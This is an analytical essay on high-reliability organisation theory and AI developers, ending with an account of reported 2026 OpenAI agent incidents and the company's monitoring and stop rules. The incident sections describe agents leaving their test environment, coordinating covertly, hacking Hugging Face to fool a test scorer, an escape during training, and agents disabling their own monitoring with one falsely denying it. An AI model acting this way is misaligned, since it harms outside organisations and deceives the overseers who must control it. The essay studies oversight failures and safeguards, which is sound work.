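Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, started from the fact that a human organisation deploys every AI system. Where errors could be catastrophic, the people and the software together need to work as an HRO. Dietterich, a computer scientist, drew three lessons:

- AI systems should help to put the five principles into practice, for example by detecting near misses and by modelling what each operator knows, so that they can route a problem to the right person.
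- Nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable.
- AI systems should monitor the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and be able to halt operations.

Face recognition shows why the surrounding organisation matters. South Wales Police used it at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also produced 2,451 false alarms, about nine in ten of all alarms. Staff at a public event could check every alarm before anyone acts on it, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to do so.

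In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing human extinction, Andrew Critch and David Krueger draw on the theory for evidence that people can run hazardous systems for decades without a serious incident. They doubt that this is enough for what they call prepotent AI, meaning AI that would transform the world in ways humanity could not stop, because it would have to stay safe indefinitely. An organisation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year would probably count as highly reliable. It has a 95 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would build prepotent AI rather than beneficial AI that lacks that power.

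Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, adopted Weick's reply to Perrow, that an organisation can centralise its culture rather than its decisions. But their method for assessing AI systems draws more on Perrow. They score coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, and consider how long people have to intervene before the system's output takes effect. They also consider the "knowledge gap" between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it.

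In 2022, Raymond Arnold asked whether high-reliability theory could help a company that was building dangerous AI. He posted *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes written after about ten hours of reading, on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He guessed that tracking failures, auditing current practices and avoiding oversimplification would transfer to AI companies, but he was less sure about deference to expertise. He later spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not putting more emphasis on high reliability, but by his own account the effort petered out.

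Dan Hendrycks and colleagues cited HROs in their wide-ranging survey, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), as evidence that organisations with a strong safety culture can avoid catastrophes. They also warned of "safetywashing", in which a company presents work as safety research even though the work does little to make AI safer relative to how capable it is.

Dietterich mainly wanted the organisations that use AI to be highly reliable, whereas Arnold later wanted the same of the companies that develop it. The Berkeley group had studied people who operate machines, not people who design new ones.

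Several papers have tried to make the idea easier to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors judge a developer's culture as well as its policies, on a scale from "pathological", where people deny problems and blame each other, to high-reliability. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, turns the principles into rules for researchers. One rule would require at least one independent, hostile attempt to reproduce any major safety claim. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on disasters from Chernobyl to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, but warn that a company cannot install a safety culture as if it were an operating system.

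### Why the idea is attractive

Nobody can yet guarantee how an advanced AI model will behave. Kroll and colleagues point out that HRO research is relevant to AI developers because it found that organisations can sometimes perform very safely even with unreliable components, if they actively manage the weaknesses.

The proposal also has a military precedent. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried the highly automated Aegis defence system, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. Dietterich, citing a book by Paul Scharre, reports that the Navy then adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers. This shows that an organisation can try HRO practices with automated weapons, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

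The best precedent comes from the software industry itself, where large internet companies keep complicated, constantly changing services running with very few interruptions. Kroll and colleagues credit a discipline called site reliability engineering, whose main tool is the error budget. A company that wants a service to work 99.9 per cent of the time has a budget of about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but the discipline deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards.

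This is a clear rule for changing who makes a decision. Product teams decide while the service is within its budget, and reliability engineers have the greater say when it is not, so nobody has to argue about whether the service is in trouble. An executive who overrides the rule has to explain why. Kroll and colleagues think the rule works mainly because leaders commit to it before they know which popular product they will have to delay.

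However, an error budget makes sense only if some failure is acceptable and people can measure it. An outage meets both conditions, since users notice it within minutes and the company can restore the service. No company could sensibly budget for catastrophes, because no number of them is acceptable. Developers could still use error budgets for lesser failures, such as the share of an AI agent's actions that exceed its instructions, and would learn a good deal from having to measure these.

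### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

The Berkeley researchers credited the carriers' record partly to four conditions: a well-understood technology, agreed goals, ample resources and close scrutiny from outsiders.

AI is not a well-understood technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and finds that emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it. Engineers could inspect the shuttle's seals and measure their erosion, but Barkett and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an AI model's strange behaviour is a warning or normal. According to Navaie, aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but nobody could calculate such a figure for AI, because there is no long accident record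 and no agreed list of the ways AI can fail.

Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate how novel AI is. Ordinary software also surprises its makers, and engineers have methods for handling this. The correction is fair, since much of what an AI company runs is ordinary software. But those methods work best when somebody can specify what each part should do, and developers train models because they cannot write that specification.

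Staff at AI developers also disagree about goals. Everyone on a carrier accepted the job itself, whereas some of these staff think their company is moving too fast. Jan Leike, who led work on alignment at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and said the company was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Barkett and colleagues list other safety researchers who left frontier developers between 2024 and 2026, several of whom said standards eroded as successive releases caused no visible harm. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. Still, deference requires trust, and a manager will hesitate to let someone who might want to stop the whole project decide on a release.

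Even people who want safety may disagree about what it requires. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that most organisations building advanced AI have a limited understanding of what counts as safety research, partly because making a model more intelligent can help or harm safety.

Time, rather than money, is probably the scarcest resource at the leading developers. The aircraft carriers had spare people and months for training, whereas Kroll and colleagues describe a permanent rush in which projects that fall behind catch up by cutting safety margins. A company cannot easily recover the time by hiring, because adding programmers to a late project often slows it down further. Barkett and colleagues attribute the hurry to competition between a few companies and to rivalry between the United States and China.

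Outside scrutiny is uneven because members of the public complain at once when a chatbot gives a bad answer but cannot see a model that is still in training. The knowledge needed to evaluate such a model comes from building one, so the gap between developers and outsiders grows every year, according to Barkett and colleagues. Developers also write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and enforce the results, which resembles Boeing's position during the certification of the MAX. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises concerns about the shortage of qualified auditors, although it notes that independent laboratories for testing consumer products appeared once demand was large enough. Governments could change outside scrutiny more directly than the other three conditions.

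AI developers therefore meet at most one of the four conditions, and they meet it more fully in money than in time. The principles might still work there, because the Berkeley group inferred the conditions from a handful of successful organisations and nobody knows whether all four are necessary. But the evidence falls well short of showing that the principles would give an AI company the safety record of an aircraft carrier.

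### Looking inside the companies

The evidence about AI companies is much more indirect than the evidence about hospitals, where researchers have surveyed thousands of nurses about safety on their wards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades what companies have published, and gives xAI's framework 50 per cent for risk culture and 75 per cent for encouraging people to speak up. The first score rests largely on a plan to survey employees, but the quoted survey covers their views on future AI capabilities, not safety at work. The second rests on short promises of anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. These promises are useful, but researchers would need to ask employees whether they would dare to use them.

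Navaie examined published research instead, in a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. Nine had a substantial discussion of their limitations. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. One person coded all the papers, and with a sample of only ten, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Even so, alignment researchers seem much more willing to discuss the limitations of their work than to have others test it.

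Barkett and colleagues suspect that AI developers are going through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they stop seeing it as a violation. Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA had treated each earlier safe flight with eroded seals as evidence that the next would be safe too. An AI developer would be doing the same if it treated each release that caused no disaster as proof that its tests were good enough.

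Barkett and colleagues base their argument on three famous disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them so well. Like Perrow's theory, their argument leaves out organisations that had the same habits but no disaster. They admit that their evidence also fits companies that are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from drift, they suggest collecting every version of the developers' safety policies and recording when each rule became stricter or looser. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting. The policies are public, so the study would be cheap.

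### Slow feedback

An aircraft carrier's crew knows within seconds whether a landing has worked, and then lands the next aircraft in much the same way. Arnold points out that power stations, control towers and hospitals share this advantage, because they repeat roughly the same task and usually discover mistakes quite soon. In AI research, by contrast, a bad choice of training method may cause no visible trouble until after the company has released the model, when the researchers are already working on another model with other faults.

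Arnold therefore thought designing new aircraft would be a better comparison than flying them, though he did not know where to find studies of it. The MAX is one such case, but it is not very encouraging, because the first crash came six years after a simulator test revealed the danger. Chip design may offer a better model. A fault in a finished chip can be ruinously expensive, so chip companies often have a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, whose only job is to find faults before production.

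Slow feedback is more of a problem for AI research than for the other work AI companies do. They also serve models to customers, supervise agents and guard their computers against intruders. These jobs go on all day and produce results quickly, so findings from studies of flight decks are more likely to apply to them.

### Who is the expert?

Arnold doubted deference to expertise because the people who are best at designing AI may not be in the habit of thinking about how it could go wrong. On an aircraft carrier, crews who know how to land aircraft usually also know how landings fail, because they have seen or heard about most of the failures. Nobody has yet seen the worst failures of a new AI model, so somebody can be very good at making models more capable without having thought much about those failures.

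Kroll and colleagues describe an example of this in health care. Developers built a model to choose which patients needed extra care, using the past cost of each patient's treatment as a proxy for how ill the patient was. In the United States, Black patients spend much less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers knew the model better than anyone and were explicitly worried about bias, but they missed this problem. Someone who knew less about machine learning and more about how patients get treatment would have had a better chance of noticing it.

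Builders also have a stake in continuing, since they may own shares in the company and have usually put months of work into the model under discussion. This can affect their judgment even if they are honest. Deferring to the appointed risk experts at Silicon Valley Bank would not have saved it. The risk department's stress test showed that a rise in interest rates could badly hurt the bank, but the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

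Builders should still have a substantial say. A critic who does not understand how a model works will raise many false alarms, and colleagues will soon stop listening. Safety specialists also have interests of their own, since their standing depends partly on there being dangers to find.

A better approach is to separate questions that people tend to ask together. The people who built a model are best placed to explain how it works. Biologists can answer part of the question of whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, and security specialists can assess whether it could break out of a test environment. Whether a remaining risk is worth taking is not a technical question, as NASA's administrator understood when he overruled his engineers in 2006. The best-informed person on one of these questions may have no special knowledge of the others. NASA's managers overlooked this when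 they trusted an expert on heat-resistant tiles about damage to a different part of the wing.

Kroll and colleagues recommend giving critics a formal role, for example in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company would name who makes each claim, who challenges it and who settles the dispute. But they cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect, because the other participants knew the dissent was only a procedure. A critic needs real doubts, access to the evidence, protection from retaliation and some influence on the decision.

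Navaie interprets deference to expertise as bringing in outside experts to criticise the work. This helps with the conflict of interest, but it is weaker than the deference the Berkeley group described, because an outside critic only gives an opinion, while the expert on the carriers made the decision.

### The objection from aviation

One objection in online discussion of Arnold's notes was that people who study air accidents usually treat deference as a cause of crashes. The co-pilot notices the captain's mistake but is too timid to say so firmly. If aviation is the model for AI safety, deference looks like a habit to get rid of.

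A well-known example is United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in December 1978 while the captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. The other two members of the crew had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to change what the captain was doing. The NTSB recommended training captains to involve their crews and other crew members to be more assertive. Airlines developed this into crew resource management, which teaches juniors to state a concern clearly and repeat it if necessary, and captains to ask for concerns and act on them.

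The objection is therefore right about deference to rank, but not about deference to expertise. The co-pilots in these accidents deferred to the captain's position although they knew something he had missed. Crew resource management tries to make the captain defer, at least for a moment, to whoever has noticed the danger. An important difference from the practice on the carriers is that the captain keeps the authority to decide throughout, while the crew give him information. An investigator can still hold the captain accountable, and can also ask whether the crew spoke up and whether the captain listened.

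AI developers could copy this more easily than full deference to expertise, because they would not have to agree beforehand on who the expert is. They would, however, have to train both junior and senior staff. An anonymous reporting line alone helps junior staff raise concerns but does not train senior staff to respond to them. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which some team training of this kind substantially improved safety, but add that a junior's objection will hold only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. For an AI developer, the short-term loss could be releasing a model after its competitors.

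The size of AI companies is another difficulty. An airliner's cockpit crew is two or three people who have learned the same procedures and will share the consequences of a mistake. At an AI company, a concern may have to pass through several layers of management, as the engineers' doubts about Columbia did, and can seem much less serious by the time it reaches senior managers.

### Which principles would transfer

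Reluctance to simplify is probably the principle that transfers best to AI developers. They rely heavily on benchmarks, standard tests that reduce a model's behaviour to a score, and Kroll and colleagues complain that the industry treats good scores as evidence of safety. A developer could adopt the principle immediately by asking, for each test, what dangerous behaviour a model could have and still pass.

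Preoccupation with failure should transfer too. Developers can hold a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Barkett and colleagues also propose a confidential, no-fault system for reporting incidents, modelled on the one in American aviation. But models behave oddly too often for anyone to investigate every case. The operators at Three Mile Island had faced a similar problem and had got used to handling small anomalies informally. A developer would need to decide in advance which kinds of anomaly it will always investigate.

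The principle of sensitivity to operations suits the part of an AI developer that runs finished models. It needs adapting for research, where the danger is less likely to be a sudden event than a gradual loosening of standards over many months, which real-time monitoring will not reveal. Comparing this year's safety rules with last year's would better serve the principle's purpose.

Commitment to resilience needs the most care because it assumes that the organisation will survive its errors and can improvise a recovery. This is reasonable for outages and many kinds of misuse, but resilience does not help with irreversible harm. Navaie argues that, where such harm is possible, researchers cannot ethically test a system to the point of failure. In those cases, a developer has to find convincing evidence before it goes ahead.

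Deference to expertise has the least support. The hospital studies could not separate its effect from that of the other principles, and at AI developers the person who knows most about a model often has the most reason to continue developing it. The principle is safer in a narrower form, in which specialists on a particular danger can delay a decision about that danger but cannot approve a release on their own. A named person with formal authority should still have to approve the release, after answering the specialists' objections in writing.

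## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and the power to stop a model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, sometimes for days. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until nine days after the break-in. OpenAI has since published a good deal about this and later incidents, so outsiders can see roughly who noticed each one, who could stop it and how long that took.

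### From the first warning to the break-in

The incidents began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models. It wanted many of the agents to work alone and offline. But on 12 May one of them left a note for others on an internal server, and on 26 May one reached the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By the end of the month a team at OpenAI had noticed both kinds of behaviour.

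On 4 July the agents' activity took the server down. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the gaps it knew about and later rebuilt the server. The rebuild happened to erase the message board that the agents had improvised there. The people leading the response did not know the board existed, although the other team had seen signs of it about forty days earlier. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests.

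Restarting was probably the most damaging decision of the summer, and the people with the relevant knowledge seem to have had no part in it. NASA's managers in 2003 at least knew that foam had hit Columbia and that engineers were worried, whereas OpenAI's responders had no reason to ask the other team anything.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve hidden data. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents looked for ways to cheat, and this led them to Hugging Face.

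The dates below come from OpenAI's timeline and from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
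| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Eight days passed between the break-in and the first attempt to stop the tests. OpenAI's staff acted on the day they received an alert, so almost all of the delay came from not knowing about the break-in.

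### Monitoring that did not cover the test

OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI confirms it did not run them on the July evaluation. It had concentrated them on the training of its most advanced models and on the agents its own staff use, because it considered those the riskiest. In August the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked in a letter whether OpenAI tests models on a separate system that it does not monitor by default. OpenAI in effect ran the July evaluation that way.

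OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, so by 10 July at the latest instead of 19 July. This may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI made the estimate after tuning its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. But even an alert a week later than OpenAI estimates would have come before the real one.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unauthorised, and a few refused to take part, but nobody was reading the logs. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called watching the logs closely "101 of agent monitoring". Delangue runs the company that was attacked, but it is hard to disagree with him.

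OpenAI's mistake was to treat a test as less dangerous than a training run. It had deliberately given the agents weaker safeguards than its customers' models have, to find out what they could do. It later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The July test combined a hacking task, weak safeguards and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning, each of which may have seemed acceptable to whoever chose it.

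### What METR was allowed to ask

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in late July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

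Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigators could explain why the agents attacked but not why nobody stopped them. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in late May and the response after 19 July. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

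OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admits it knew that a published investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its findings.

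Thompson warns that overseers who know more may also depend more on those they oversee, and this case fits that warning closely. METR learned far more than any outsider could have learned from public documents, but it was there at OpenAI's invitation. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not depend on being invited back. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover root causes, the safeguards that were active and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

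### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

A second problem arose on 7 August, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

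On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many workloads involving Astra. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any of its development for safety reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed the new measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face.

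The part of the pause that concerned Astra resembles an error budget in that OpenAI had committed to slowing down before it knew which model would be affected. However, OpenAI also judged whether Astra had reached the threshold and decided when the work could resume.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

The August announcement also set out a rule for deciding when to stop a run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it works:

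1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or small piece of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions and reasoning.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up concerning activity.
3. If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
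4. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test, can use tools. It would therefore now cover ExploitGym. For Astra, the monitoring covers every use of the model with tools.

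Suppose the detectors pick up something odd in a test at 2:00 a.m. At 2:20 the automated investigators conclude that an agent has probably contacted a computer outside its test environment, and they page the three teams. By 2:35 a security engineer has confirmed the contact. A researcher thinks a colleague gave permission for it, but the colleague is asleep and does not answer the phone. If the colleague rings back before 2:50 and can show that the contact was part of the test, the test carries on. Otherwise the teams should pause it at 2:50, even if everyone awake believes the contact was probably harmless.

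This rule reverses the burden of proof that NASA put on its engineers before the loss of Columbia. Doubt now counts in favour of stopping, which makes sense because a pause usually does much less harm than an attack. If only one unresolved alert in twenty is real, the rule causes nineteen needless pauses for every useful one. That is still worthwhile if a real incident does more than nineteen times as much harm as a pause. Too many false alarms could also tire staff, who may then dismiss alerts too readily.

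The agents could also do a lot in an hour. They posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour between the new board's first message on the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. Over fifty agents had found the board within a few hours.

An alert pages three teams, but the rule does not specify who decides. If the research team is sure the alert is false and the safety team is not, the rule seems to imply that the run should pause because the matter is unsettled, but OpenAI does not spell this out. The researchers also have the most to lose from a pause. And "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause", since somebody would have to notice and object if they did not.

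OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it). If the monitored models keep 1,000 chips busy, watching them takes about 200 more. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot work out how much compute monitoring uses overall. The carriers similarly committed people to "just watching".

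### The stop that failed in September

On 20 September, a research model in training bypassed its restrictions and contacted a chatbot on the internet while trying to answer a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic mechanism should have shut the run down, but it failed. The run continued for about two and a half more hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

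In July OpenAI did not know enough to act, but in September someone knew enough after 18 minutes and the run still continued. If this was a highest-priority alert, the teams should have paused the run by the 45th minute and were about two hours late. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked. That would fit Perrow's complaint that backups make people less careful, because they believe a device will catch the problem.

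September was still much better than July, when the agents used their new board for eleven days before anyone began to stop the tests.

OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume after checking its fixes and trying harder to break its own defences. It would not resume training the model involved, and planned to start a new training run instead. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

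### A halt within 35 seconds

By 10 November OpenAI had a central system, Control Room, for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains the process. A monitor or a person marks a job as stopped, and the system refuses the job's next request for output. There is a delay because the system stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all requests are refused until it is working again.

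The 35 seconds start when a person or program decides to stop the job. Under the August rule, detection can take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so the halt would account for about 1 per cent of the total. A faster halt would not have helped in July, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. In September, if the system had halted the run when the alert came, the model would have stopped before the 16th minute instead of after more than two and a half hours.

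Automatic stops can also remove most of the time it takes to decide, because a machine makes the first decision and people review it afterwards. Control Room lets the monitors pause a job themselves if the risk is serious enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

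All of this depends on the monitors, because Control Room protects itself against tampering but cannot halt a job that no monitor or person has flagged. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

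### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

OpenAI's rule resembles the stop authority of sailors on a carrier's flight deck in that nobody has to prove there is a danger before stopping. But a sailor acts alone and within seconds on something he can see, while three teams at OpenAI have up to half an hour to interpret a record that may be extremely long.

OpenAI's August posts do not make clear whether a single employee may stop a run. On 26 August OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart, but its post did not include those rules. Someone stopped the September run by hand, so at least some staff have the technical means. This does not show that staff know they may stop a run without asking a manager.

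OpenAI could copy the sailor's rule with little loss. It could let anyone who works on a run pause it through Control Room, require them to explain the pause the next day, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. Researchers might occasionally lose several hours of expensive computing when a nervous colleague pauses a run, but the company already accepts similar losses from its automated monitors.

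The events of early July show that restarting needs a stricter rule than stopping. Whoever approves a restart should have to find out what every team has seen, not just the team that handled the incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes some way towards this by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of incidents. The paper treats a full safety case as something to work towards, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

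In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Writing a safety case would have helped in July if it had made someone ask whether the agents were isolated, but it would have helped much less if the author had relied only on what the incident team knew. The reviewer's independence also matters, because an employee who has to approve a run the company has already paid for is in much the same position as Boeing's authorised representatives.

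### Protection for people who raise concerns

Someone who fears losing their job for stopping a run is unlikely to use their right to stop it. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They also feared that OpenAI would retreat from a recent safety commitment.

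OpenAI denies this. It says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and has not abandoned the commitment. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, because a safety researcher who works with outsiders handles sensitive information all the time, and a company can enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against people it finds troublesome. The effect on other staff depends more on what they believe happened than on what did. The three warned of a "chilling" effect in their open letter (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). If colleagues now hesitate to raise an alarm, OpenAI has a problem even if it had good grounds for all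 three dismissals.

On the carriers, people who halted operations for good reason were publicly congratulated, so everyone on deck saw how those who spoke up were treated. OpenAI could reduce the suspicion by letting someone independent review any dismissal of safety staff and publish the conclusion. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking for whistleblower protection and for OpenAI's pause to continue until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The article appeared on 31 October, a month after the September pause had ended.

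### Who has answered to whom

OpenAI has explained itself to the public at length, but often late and sometimes only after others had found out. Earlier in the year, a group of its agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had seen around twenty edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees had told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

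The Australian government also learned of an incident about three months after it happened. In June an agent got round the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the authorities in September, and said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. The company may itself have discovered the breach late, which would explain part of the delay and would be a failure of monitoring rather than of candour. Whatever the reason, the government could not check its own systems for damage or question OpenAI about the breach in the meantime.

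OpenAI's disclosures became more regular in the autumn. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). TechSpot notes that Anthropic has also admitted that its agents left a test environment and hacked three organisations. Publishing cases is useful to everyone who runs agents, but in Bovens's terms it is transparency and not yet accountability.

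Congress comes closer, since House members have asked OpenAI detailed questions and TechSpot reports that the Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation. Congress can demand explanations and embarrass a company, and it could eventually change the law. In its two long August posts, OpenAI names nobody as responsible for leaving the July test unmonitored or for restarting it, whereas a naval inquiry would have begun with the captain's responsibility.

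California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Unlike METR or members of Congress writing a letter, a court can order a company to hand over evidence and impose consequences. The dispute over what was foreseeable will probably depend partly on what OpenAI's staff saw in late May. OpenAI has already conceded that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It can reply that nobody in May could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. By Thompson's standard, this would not excuse an executive who should have known that agents with forbidden internet access would probably do some kind of harm.

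## Company frameworks and laws on who decides about frontier AI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. No law required government approval before the release. The company's own rules determined who could decide to release it, and the laws that now apply to frontier AI developers mostly build on such rules.

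### The release of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger of such harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

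A release passes through four stages:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model. They begin with automated tests and decide beforehand which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If they need more evidence, they can bring in experts to attack the model or commission outside studies.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do.
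3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and reverse it.

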